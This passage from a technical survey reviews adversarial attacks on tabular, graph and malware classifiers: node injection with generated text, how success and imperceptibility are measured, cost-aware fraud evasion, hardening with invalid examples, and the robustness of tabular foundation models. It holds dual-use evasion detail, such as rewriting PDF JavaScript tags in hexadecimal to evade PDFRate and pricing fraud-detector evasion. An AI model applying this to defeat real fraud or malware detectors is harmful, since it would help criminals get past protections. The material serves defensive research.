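| GCN, Fitness-small | 41.3% | 10.4% | 42.3% | 91.1% |
| EGNNGuard, Books-History | 17.1% | 14.0% | 43.0% | 51.2% |
| EGNNGuard, Fitness-small | 5.9% | 4.0% | 78.5% | 93.9% |

The scoring helped a lot on the short titles in Fitness-small but made no difference against the GCN on Books-History. TDGIA, which injects embeddings without any text, did best there but did poorly against EGNNGuard.

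Choosing dissimilar text can succeed against a defence that cuts dissimilar edges because two texts about fitness products still have a lot in common, so even the least similar candidate may stay above the threshold. TDGIA's embeddings are not restricted in this way and can fall below it.

WTGIA's weak results don't show that its texts are generally harmless. The target models appear to use embeddings from the language model BERT, whereas WTGIA optimises word presence, so its texts had to transfer to another encoder. ATAG-LLM scores its candidates with BERT, and the paper reports no test with a second encoder. ATAG-LLM's advantage could shrink if the defender used a different one.

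The budget is also generous. Products in Fitness-small have at most about eight neighbours on average, so 20 injected ones would often outnumber the genuine ones. With five injected nodes, ATAG-LLM still succeeded against the GCN on 73.2% of targets. With ten, the success rate fell from 85.8% to 43.5% when the attacker had to link to nearby products instead of the target itself.

### GraphTextack: borrowing from existing nodes

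*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) studies a poisoning attack, which adds nodes before the defender trains the model. It uses evolutionary search, as MOEVA does for tables, to choose a new node's edges and content together. Each candidate specifies which existing nodes to link to and a class from which to draw the new node's features.

A candidate's score is the sum of two terms. The first is the average change in the target model's confidence for nodes within two steps of the new node. The second is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph. The attack gets the confidence values by querying the target model, so it needs no gradients or surrogate model.

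Drawing features from real nodes avoids most of the inversion problem. If the attack copies the whole embedding of an existing paper, a matching text exists, because the attacker can resubmit that paper's abstract. But a repository could easily detect an exact duplicate, and a paraphrase would have a slightly different embedding. Ma and colleagues describe no step that writes a new text, so their results measure attacks with plausible embeddings, and an attacker would still have to write the matching text.

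They tested the method on models that combine a language-model encoder with a graph network. The figures below are accuracies for one of these models, One-for-All, after adding nodes equal to 1%, 3% or 5% of the original graph.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, WTGIA | 80.95% | 76.35% | 69.63% | 65.80% |
| Cora, GraphTextack | 80.95% | 73.99% | 65.75% | 62.02% |
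| WikiCS, WTGIA | 76.31% | 71.87% | 64.17% | 60.95% |
| WikiCS, GraphTextack | 76.31% | 71.69% | 64.58% | 61.35% |

GraphTextack was clearly stronger than WTGIA on Cora. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, WTGIA did slightly better at the two larger budgets, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Because WTGIA writes an actual text for each node while GraphTextack uses borrowed embeddings, GraphTextack's results are less impressive than the figures alone suggest.

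On WikiCS, the confidence term, which requires querying the model, contributed more than PageRank. At the 5% budget, accuracy was 61.35% with the full method, 66.83% without the confidence term, and 61.97% without PageRank.

The queries may be the least realistic part of the attack. For each new node, the search evaluates 30 candidates in each of 50 generations. Adding 135 nodes to Cora, which is 5% of the graph, could therefore take about 200,000 trial injections, although storing earlier answers would reduce the number. Each trial needs the model's confidence on a graph that includes the proposed node. A public repository wouldn't normally let someone add and withdraw papers thousands of times to see how the predictions for their neighbours change.

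## Measuring success against imperceptibility

A published attack success rate depends on the stage at which researchers count successes and on which records they include in the denominator. Many studies also measure how noticeable the changes are, but in different ways, and some researchers doubt that small changes are the right goal for tabular data.

### One attack, four success rates

In an invented test with invented numbers, an attacker alters 100 loan applications that a lender's model correctly refuses.

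| Where successes are counted | Successes | Change since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded vectors | 92 | |
| After conversion to raw records | 71 | Rounding and argmax undo 23 successes and turn 2 failures into successes |
| After validity checks | 38 | 33 records change a date of birth or contain totals that don't add up |
| After a fresh pass through the system | 29 | The lender's software recomputes derived features, and the model refuses 9 applications again |

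Researchers could report 92%, 71%, 38% or 29% for this attack, but only 29% is the valid success rate. They could also report 76% by dividing the 29 final successes by the 38 records that reached the last stage. A repair step might make some of the 33 invalid records valid, as CaFA's solver did, but the repaired records would also need to be retested.

The denominator also matters if the model makes mistakes before the attack. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* counts a success whenever the prediction differs from the true label. On the Adult data, a logistic regression model was 85.26% accurate, and FGSM succeeded on 84.95% of records. In all 15 combinations of dataset and model, the best attack's success rate was within three percentage points of the model's accuracy.

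This is probably because the attacks flipped nearly every prediction. With two classes, flipping predictions makes the model's correct answers wrong but also corrects its original mistakes, so the success rate equals the original accuracy. An attack that almost never failed can therefore have a success rate of only 85%.

The opposite happens if the attack pushes each record away from its true label, because the model's existing errors then count as successes. Attacking only records that the model classifies correctly avoids both problems.

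Few studies check enough rules to report the third row of the table. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, all of which measured how often the attack worked, while 44 considered feasibility in some form. Of the 53, 38 enforced structural constraints such as types, ranges and valid categories, 33 kept immutable features fixed, and 28 dealt with relations between fields. Only 13 did all three. Among the 28, 19 enforced relations explicitly, and 13 relied at least partly on implicit methods, mostly generative models, which often break these relations.

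### Seven properties and four measures

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* lists seven properties of an imperceptible attack and gives formulas for four of them. If x is the original record, x′ the altered one, V the covariance matrix of the data and σᵢ the standard deviation of field i, the four measures are:

- Proximity is the distance ‖x′ − x‖ₚ, using L2, L∞ or L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).
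- Sparsity is the number of fields for which x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance √((x′ − x)V⁻¹(x′ − x)ᵀ).
- Sensitivity is Σ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|/σᵢ over the numeric fields.

Lower values are better for all four. Suppose an applicant's income rises from 40,000 to 43,000 euros and their open accounts fall from three to two. On the scales used earlier, these are changes of 0.015 and 0.1, so the L2 distance is about 0.101 and the sparsity is 2. If the standard deviations are 0.15 for income and 0.1 for accounts, the sensitivity is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Nearly all of it comes from the change in accounts, because most applicants have a similar number of accounts, so a change of one stands out more.

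Deviation accounts for correlations between fields. Suppose income and total debt have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a deviation of 1.03, because people with higher incomes tend to have more debt. Raising income and lowering debt by the same amounts gives 4.47. Proximity and sensitivity are the same in both cases if each field is measured in standard deviations.

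The other three properties are immutability, feasibility (each value makes practical sense) and feature interdependency (related fields stay consistent). Together they roughly amount to validity, but the study judges them from individual examples instead of measuring them. An attack can therefore score well on all four measures and still produce invalid records.

### Five attacks on eleven datasets

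He and colleagues applied the four measures on a larger scale in TabAttackBench. They tested three L∞ attacks and two L2 attacks, with random noise as a baseline. The L∞ attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but starts from the original record instead of a random point nearby. The L2 attacks were DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

The targets were logistic regression, a plain neural network (MLP), and two attention-based networks, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Three of the eleven datasets mixed numbers and categories, and the other eight were purely numeric. The datasets ranged from 569 to a million records.

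The L∞ attacks generally succeeded more often, while the L2 attacks stayed closer to the original records and produced fewer outliers. Here are the results for two of the mixed datasets. The ranges are across models, except for the Electricity distances, which are for logistic regression only.

| Dataset and measure | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, L2 distance | 0.64–4.42 | 0.00–0.13 | 0.30–0.41 |
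| Adult, outlier rate | about 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| Electricity, L2 distance | about 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, outlier rate | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

The clearest evidence that an attack can be both effective and inconspicuous comes from the Electricity dataset, where the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on nearly 100% of records against three of the four models and produced few outliers. On Adult, it succeeded less often than the L∞ attacks, and its distances were small partly because it changed so little. On the phoneme dataset, it changed no features against logistic regression, so its distance was zero. An attack that returns every record unchanged would score the same, yet He and colleagues present this result as evidence that the attack finds minimal changes. Their earlier study avoided this problem by measuring imperceptibility only for attacks that succeeded on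 at least 30% of records.

Outlier rates also need a baseline. On the jm1 dataset, the Carlini and Wagner attack also left records unchanged against logistic regression, yet its lowest outlier rate for any model was 16%. This suggests that at least 16% of the genuine records already counted as outliers. On the Breast Cancer data, even the two L2 attacks had outlier rates of 67% to 93%.

He and colleagues state that they used a budget of ε = 0.3 for all three L∞ attacks when measuring imperceptibility, but they probably used the separate budgets that an appendix lists for each dataset and model. Some of the distances are too large for a budget of 0.3. Phoneme has five features, so the L2 distance under that budget can't exceed √5 × 0.3 = 0.67, yet FGSM's average distance against TabTransformer was 1.05. The appendix budgets were chosen where the success rate levels off, and the one for this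 combination is 1. Even 0.3 is generous, since it would allow an income to change by 60,000 euros on a scale from 0 to 200,000.

Different attack budgets could explain some of the differences that the benchmark attributes to the models. On the house_16H dataset, the L∞ attacks had distances of about 0.9 against logistic regression and TabTransformer but only about 0.3 against the other two models. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' decision boundaries differ in complexity. But the appendix gives budgets of 0.3 for the first two models and 0.1 for the others, the same 3:1 ratio. A fairer comparison would find the smallest budget at which each attack reaches a given success rate, then measure the changes to the inputs at that budget.

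The benchmark one-hot encodes categories and doesn't describe decoding them or checking validity, so its success rates belong in the first row of the loan table. When attacking the neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed almost none of the category coordinates, while PGD changed about half, which He and colleagues attribute to its projection step.

PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. A category coordinate begins at 0 or 1, so about half of all random shifts push it out of range, and clipping undoes those. The other half remain even if they don't help the attack. With a budget of 0.3, argmax would restore every original category.

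The lack of changes under FGSM also needs an explanation, since FGSM moves every coordinate whose gradient isn't zero. Either the gradients for the categories were zero or clipping undid the moves. Clipping alone is unlikely to be the reason, because FGSM changed 40% to 52% of the category coordinates against logistic regression. The cause may be the way the code feeds categories into the networks, so the result is weak evidence that those networks resist category changes.

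To rank the attacks, He and colleagues combine the four measures into an imperceptibility score. They use a harmonic mean so that a weakness in one measure will affect the result. But a harmonic mean gives most weight to the smallest value, and small values are good here, so one excellent result can hide three poor ones. For example, four values of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.1, while three values of 1 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.04, which counts as a better score.

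By this score, DeepFool had the best balance of success and imperceptibility, while the Carlini and Wagner attack was inconspicuous but often failed. DeepFool also did better than the L∞ attacks on the individual measures, although its advantage depends partly on the generous budgets.

Success rates also depend on how the attack is tuned. With FT-Transformer on the Breast Cancer data, BIM's success rate fell from about 35% to nearly zero as its perturbation budget grew. On another dataset it fell from 100% to about 40%. When He et al. reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the drop disappeared. The attack had been overshooting, which made the model seem more robust to larger perturbations.

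### Weighting fields by importance

LowProFool replaces the ordinary distance with one that makes changes to important fields more expensive. If δ is the perturbation and v contains a weight for each field, it looks for a successful attack that minimises

‖δ ⊙ v‖ₚ²,

where ⊙ means multiplying field by field. The weight is the absolute value of the field's correlation with the outcome. The assumption is that experts look mainly at fields that matter to the decision, so they are less likely to notice changes elsewhere.

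Suppose income has a correlation of 0.5 with loan repayment and the hour of the application has a correlation of 0.05. The attack can then move the application from midnight to 11 p.m., a change of 1 that covers the field's full range, with the same weighted size (0.05) as changing income by only 0.1.

The weighting seems to reduce effectiveness only slightly. In six tests on two numeric datasets, LowProFool had the same success rate as DeepFool in five and a rate about two percentage points lower in the sixth.

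Correlation can be a poor estimate of a field's importance. It measures only straight-line relationships, one field at a time. If 20% of applicants aged 20 default, 5% of those aged 45 and 20% of those aged 70, and the three groups are the same size, age has a correlation of zero with default. LowProFool could then change an applicant's age from 20 to 70 without penalty, although a loan officer would look at age. Two fields, such as income and loan size, can also matter only in combination. The attack leaves out unordered categories because they have no such correlation.

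A more direct approach is to base the weights on what reviewers inspect. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Cartella and colleagues did something similar for fraud detection, using distances that reflect how likely a human inspector is to check each field.

### Attacker cost and gain

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that attacks on fraud detectors should not be judged by how small their changes are. Their example is a fraudulent payment of 200 dollars sent from an Android phone. It is unclear whether a change to 201 dollars is imperceptible, and a change from Android to iPhone has no natural size. A fraudster who gets 2,000 dollars past the detector also does more damage than one who gets 201 dollars through, although the change is much larger.

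They replace distance with the cost of making the changes, c(x, x′), which must stay within a budget. The costs can differ by direction, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it. They also introduce a gain g, the amount the attacker receives if the attack succeeds. The attacker's profit, which they call utility, is

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each record its own budget of g − τ. An attacker can then spend up to 1,980 dollars on a payment of 2,000 if they want a profit of 20, but only 180 on a payment of 200.

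An altered record counts as an attack if a fraudster can submit it and reaches their goal with it, even if its true label changes.

Their search changes one field at a time. At each step, it tries the permitted changes and picks the one that improves the model's score most per dollar. For example, if switching devices costs $0.10 and improves the score by 0.05, the improvement is 0.5 per dollar. If a new payment card costs $20 and improves the score by 0.4, the improvement is 0.02 per dollar, so the search switches devices first. Restricting numeric fields to a grid of values makes the search faster, but it can miss cheaper attacks between grid points.

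They tested the attack on three datasets:

- IEEECIS contains about 600,000 payments, some of them fraudulent. The attacker can change the device for 0.10 dollars, the email domain for 0.20 and the type of card for 20. The gain is the amount of the payment.
- TwitterBot contains about 3,400 accounts run by people or bots. The attacker can buy features such as likes and retweets. The gain is the number of followers, which in effect values each follower at one dollar.
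- HomeCredit contains about 300,000 loan applicants. The attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields, at prices from 0.10 dollars for the hour of the application to 1,000 for a forged diploma. The gain is the size of the loan.

The table below shows average success rates across logistic regression, the tree-based XGBoost and TabNet.

| Dataset | Lower cost limit | Higher cost limit | Cost no greater than gain |
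|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS (limits of 10 and 30 dollars) | 45.3% | 56.6% | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot (limits of 1,000 and 10,000 dollars) | 80.2% | 85.4% | 21.6% |

On TwitterBot, most successful attacks cost more than they were worth, so the success rate under a fixed budget greatly overstates the threat from someone seeking a profit. On IEEECIS, requiring attacks to break even made almost no difference, because changing all three fields costs only $20.30. Nearly every attack against TabNet there could succeed, with an average profit of $125.

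A version of PGD adapted to the same costs succeeded less often than the greedy search, and its attacks cost more. The greedy search also came close to the minimum possible cost. On IEEECIS, its attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average across the three models, but the median ratio was 1. The average was higher because a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

The criterion also changed which defences worked. On HomeCredit, Kireev and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks within the same fixed budget for every record. This did little against attackers seeking a profit, and with a budget of $4,000 it increased their profit in some tests. Training with budgets based on each loan's value worked better. When it protected only against profits above $1 million, attackers' success rates fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

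These results depend on estimates of cost and gain. Kireev and colleagues took some prices from darknet markets and guessed others. They counted the whole loan as gain, which assumes that the borrower repays nothing. They also treated the changeable fields as independent and avoided those with known dependencies, so their figures don't include losses from relational constraints. A defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, but if the estimate is too high, the model may be less secure than it seems.

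### When someone reviews the records

Imperceptibility matters more when people or anomaly detectors examine the records. For example, a bank may send unusual payments to an analyst, who may catch an attack that fooled the model.

The four measures aren't equally relevant to such a review. An analyst usually sees the finished record, not the one the attacker started from. They can't tell that a payment of 2,000 dollars was originally going to be 200, so proximity and sparsity are poor predictors of what they will notice. Whether 2,000 dollars is unusual for that card matters more, and an outlier rate comes closer to measuring that. Proximity and sparsity become useful when the analyst has an earlier version, such as last month's loan application or a backup of a patient's file.

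A reviewer may also see something different from the model's input. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Gressel and colleagues argue that plausibility should be judged on the original object, before feature extraction. A phishing page can change enough to produce a very different feature vector while looking the same in a browser.

Kireev and colleagues suggest combining cost and imperceptibility by treating detection as a loss. Suppose a new card costs 20 dollars and a detected payment earns nothing. If reviewers catch 2% of 200-dollar payments, the expected profit is 0.98 × 200 − 20 = 176 dollars. If they catch 30% of 2,000-dollar payments, it is 0.7 × 2,000 − 20 = 1,380 dollars. The larger payments remain more profitable until reviewers catch about 90% of them. If a single detection closes an account worth thousands of dollars to the fraudster, the smaller payments may be the better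 choice.

This calculation needs an actual detection rate, which distances can't provide. Only 11 of the 53 studies in the review considered plausibility, and 6 considered whether the altered record kept its true meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe plausibility checks, including rounding, range limits, feature weights and distance to the nearest training record, that can run without anyone looking at the altered records.

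A direct test is to give experienced reviewers a mix of genuine and altered records without telling them which is which. The genuine records are essential as a baseline. If reviewers flag 20 of 50 altered records and 18 of 50 genuine ones, they can barely tell the two apart, though the first figure alone would make the attack look fairly conspicuous.

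## What invalid examples can tell a defender

Attacks that stop at the encoded vector are popular partly because they are fast. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed attacks on text, network traffic and malware. Attacks that produce realistic inputs took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as those that don't. A defender might therefore hope that a fast attack gives a worst-case estimate, or that training on its invalid outputs protects against valid ones. A defender who spends the extra time on a constrained attack might also hope that a model that withstands it is safe.

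### When an unconstrained attack gives a worst case

Suppose a lender's model correctly refuses 100 invented applications. For 90 of them, some vector within the perturbation budget would change the decision, but only 60 of those have a valid record that does so. The model's robustness to real attackers is 40%. A perfect unconstrained search would give an estimate of 10%, which is pessimistic, as the defender hoped. But a weaker search that finds harmful vectors for only 50 applications would give an estimate of 50%, which is too optimistic.

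The estimate is a worst case only if the search region contains every valid record the attacker could submit and the search finds nearly all the harmful vectors in it. Distance limits often exclude some valid records. For example, an L2 limit of 0.5 rules out every one-hot category swap, even one that costs a fraudster only ten cents.

A test meant to measure the worst case also has to count invalid outputs as successful attacks. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts them as failures, and its unconstrained attack often looks weaker than its constrained one.

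The benchmark covers the four datasets used to test CAA (URL, LCLD, WiDS and CTU) and a malware dataset with 24,222 features. The researchers evaluated more than 200 models, using five neural-network designs with and without adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data. Some models also train on synthetic records, either from one of five generators or from Cutmix, which mixes the fields of two real records from the same class.

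The next table shows the percentage of phishing addresses in the URL dataset that each design classified correctly after ordinary training.

| Model | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

Someone choosing a model based on the unconstrained results would pick RLN, which is among the easiest to fool with valid records. On LCLD, the unconstrained attack had no effect on any of the five designs, while the constrained one reduced RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to zero. The unconstrained attack probably found many vectors that fooled the models but broke the constraints, so the scoring discarded them.

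After adversarial training without synthetic data, the five designs ranked in the same order on URL under both attacks, and the two attacks' results differed by less than three percentage points. But a defender can't know in advance that the rankings will agree, and checking requires running the constrained attack anyway.

### Why surviving an attack doesn't prove safety

A constrained attack can fail because no harmful record exists, because the search missed one, or because a false rule or a tight budget excluded it. CAPGD failed on CTU because its search was weak, since MOEVA then fooled the same models.

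A model can also score well under attack by flagging almost everything, because TabularBench attacks only the class that an attacker wants to disguise. With adversarial training, TabNet caught 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack, the best result among the five designs trained without synthetic data. But its precision on unaltered data was only 62.6%, which in a balanced dataset means it flagged about 59% of genuine addresses as phishing. Another version of TabNet, trained on LCLD with synthetic data, was 100% robust because it predicted that every borrower would default.

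Less extreme versions of this trade-off are easier to miss. On LCLD, adding synthetic records from the generator CTGAN to adversarial training raised VIME's accuracy under attack from 10.4% to 76.8%. I estimate from the published precision and recall that the change also raised the share of good borrowers refused from about 35% to 53%.

### Training on PDF files that could not exist

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether training on invalid examples protects against valid ones. They used four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost classify a file by its structure, recording which paths lead to its internal objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate that use content and metadata, one with real-valued features and one with binary ones.

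The real attack, EvadeML, is an evolutionary search that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in an actual PDF. It runs each candidate in a sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. The alternative, which takes less compute, changes features directly, one at a time, to lower the detector's score while limiting the distance from the original. It keeps binary features binary but doesn't check whether a working malicious file could have the resulting combination of features.

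To harden a detector, the researchers attacked it, added the successful examples to the training data with the label "malicious", retrained it, and repeated the process. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out for testing. The table shows the percentage that failed to evade each detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained with EvadeML | Retrained on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed |
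|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2 | 96 | 100 | not tested |
| PDFRate, binary | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

Invalid examples were enough for the real-valued PDFRate but left a large gap for the two structural detectors, SL2013 and Hidost. Most of that gap closed when the researchers stopped the attack from altering conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. One such feature is the path to a script that runs when the file opens. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved, and only seven of Hidost's 961.

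A likely reason for the improvement is that an unrestricted attack can make a file look harmless by deleting its script. The resulting vector describes a file that is harmless, but retraining labels it malicious. The detector then learns to flag harmless files and gains little protection against attackers who have to keep the script. This would also explain why fixing the conserved features reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

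Choosing these features by intuition is risky. Fixing only those related to JavaScript made SL2013 100% robust to EvadeML but Hidost only 53% robust.

When the attacker switched methods, detectors trained on feature changes resisted the new attacks better than those hardened with EvadeML. MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add features to malicious files, evaded most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors every time but never evaded those trained on feature changes with conserved features fixed. This comparison may favour training on feature changes, because MalGAN produces feature vectors without building the files. But an attack that did build files gave a similar result. It rewrote tags such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, which PDF readers can decode but PDFRate's feature extractor missed. The real-valued PDFRate hardened with EvadeML detected 30% of these files, while the version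 trained on feature changes detected them all.

A detector trained on one real attack can learn patterns specific to that attack, while a search with looser validity constraints covers more of what other attackers might do.

### Why results differ between text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues made a similar comparison in three areas. For text, they compared DeepWordBug, which takes little compute and misspells words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", with TextFooler, a realistic attack that substitutes synonyms. For botnet traffic, they compared ordinary PGD with FENCE, which keeps related features consistent. For Windows malware, they compared PGD with AIMED, which edits program files and checks that they still work.

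The table shows the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Task and test attack | No hardening | Hardened with the cheap attack | Hardened with the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
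| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Whether the training examples were valid doesn't explain how well hardening worked. None of the PGD examples for botnet traffic obeyed the dataset's rules, yet training on them protected the model completely against FENCE. For malware, the researchers also trained on examples from MoEvA2, a version of MOEVA, all of which obeyed the written rules. The resulting accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, slightly lower than with no hardening.

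Increasing the number of invalid examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for malware, and training four times as long on misspellings never protected the model as well as training on TextFooler's examples.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to where the examples lie in feature space. For botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved records in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the similarity between AIMED and the attacks that take little compute was only 0.39.

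AIMED also moved files much further than the attacks that take little compute. The researchers divide the distance an attack moves an input by the distance to the nearest genuine input of the attacker's target class. The average ratio was 42.26 for AIMED and about 0.02 for the attacks that take little compute. The table lists a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2 and zero for AIMED, but these two entries appear to be swapped. If so, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average.

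Direction and distance don't fully predict the outcome. The text attacks were as closely aligned as the botnet attacks, with similarities of about 0.9, but misspellings gave only partial protection. The researchers point out that the misspelled examples were more tightly bunched than TextFooler's.

The three experiments also used different models and training methods. The botnet model was a neural network that faced new attacks throughout training. The malware model was a random forest, and the PGD examples came from an attack on a separate neural network, so they may not have exposed the forest's own weaknesses. A defender with a few real attack examples could compare their directions with those of examples that take little compute to generate, but should still test the retrained model against a real attack.

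The malware experiment also casts doubt on TabularBench's conclusion that all its malware models are completely robust because CAA barely affected them. AIMED got about a quarter of the detected malware past a random forest that used the same 24,222 features. The random forest differs from TabularBench's models, but the result shows how much an attack on feature vectors may miss when real edits change a file's features substantially.

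### Models that classify from examples in context

A tabular foundation model learns from many synthetic tables and can then classify records from a new table without further training. With each new record, it receives a set of labelled examples called the context. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, giving them contexts of up to 10,000 records. The attacker knew the model's weights and the context but could change only the record to be classified.

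Besides testing the original models, the researchers tried two defences. One fine-tunes the weights on attacked records. The other leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part while the model uses the other four as its context.
3. Replace the original records in that part with the altered ones, keeping their correct labels.
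4. Do the same for the other parts, then repeat with new splits for up to 20 rounds, always starting each attack from the original record.

The table shows the percentage of records in the attacked class that the models classified correctly under CAA.

| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2, weights trained with CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
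| TabPFNv2, context altered with CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| TabPFNv2, context altered with CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, none | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabICL, weights trained with CAA | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| TabICL, context altered with CAPGD | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| TabICL, context altered with CAA | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

Altering the context with CAA worked best in every case and lowered overall accuracy on unaltered data by at most about two percentage points. Djilani and colleagues suggest that altering the context works better than fine-tuning because these models rely more on their context than on their weights for a new task.

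CAPGD and CAA both take the table's rules into account, so the gap between their results shows that the strength of the search also matters. With a context altered by CAPGD, TabPFNv2 classified 94.7% of phishing addresses correctly under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, which is almost the same as its accuracy without a defence. A defender who tested only with CAPGD would have thought the problem nearly solved. Even the CAA figures may be too high, since the undefended models' accuracy on URL fell by more than half when CAA's evolutionary stage ran for 200 generations instead of 50.

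The strongest conventional models still had higher scores, but some of those scores are misleading. On URL, an adversarially trained TabNet had 91.8% accuracy under attack, but it is apparently the TabularBench model that flags most genuine addresses. TabICL with its altered context scored 75.6%, and its precision on unaltered data was 94.3%.

Keeping the context secret offers some protection, but the amount varies with the data. On LCLD, TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack was 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the context and relied on transfer, compared with 9.2% when the attacker had all of it. On WiDS, the figures were 36.9% and 30.8%.

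### Rejecting records that break the rules

A defender can also check each record against the rules and quarantine any that violate them before they reach the model. This stops attacks that ignore the rules. It would have caught every PGD example in the botnet experiment and 98% of the malware examples from a version of MoEvA2 without constraints. For text, a spelling check filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

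The validity check gives little protection once the attacker knows the rules. TabularBench counts invalid outputs as failed attacks, so its unconstrained results effectively show how a system with such a check performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. On CTU, the unconstrained attack had no effect on the ordinary TabNet, but CAA, a constrained attack, fooled the same model on every botnet record.

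The rules are hard to keep secret. Many follow from the meaning of the fields, and an attacker can find others by trial and error, for example by submitting a loan application whose total debt is one euro more than the sum of the individual debts. If the system asks for a correction, it probably checks the sum. Computing the total instead of asking for it prevents this test and also keeps honest applicants from making addition errors.

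A check can also miss the same things as the model. If the software that extracts features from a PDF doesn't recognise a tag written in hexadecimal, a rule based on those features won't detect it either.

A rule that follows from a definition, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts, should reject genuine users only when their data contains a mistake. But a rule mined from data may also reject people who are merely unusual, such as the married 40-year-old student in the bank example.

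Because attacks are usually rare, a modest false-alarm rate can flag many more genuine users than attackers. Suppose a bank used CaFA's 5,000 mined rules to screen 10,000 genuine applications and 20 altered ones. At the rates Ben-Tov and colleagues measured, the rules would reject 1,170 genuine applications and about 15 altered ones. The smaller set of 100 rules would reject about 90 genuine applications but catch one or two altered ones.
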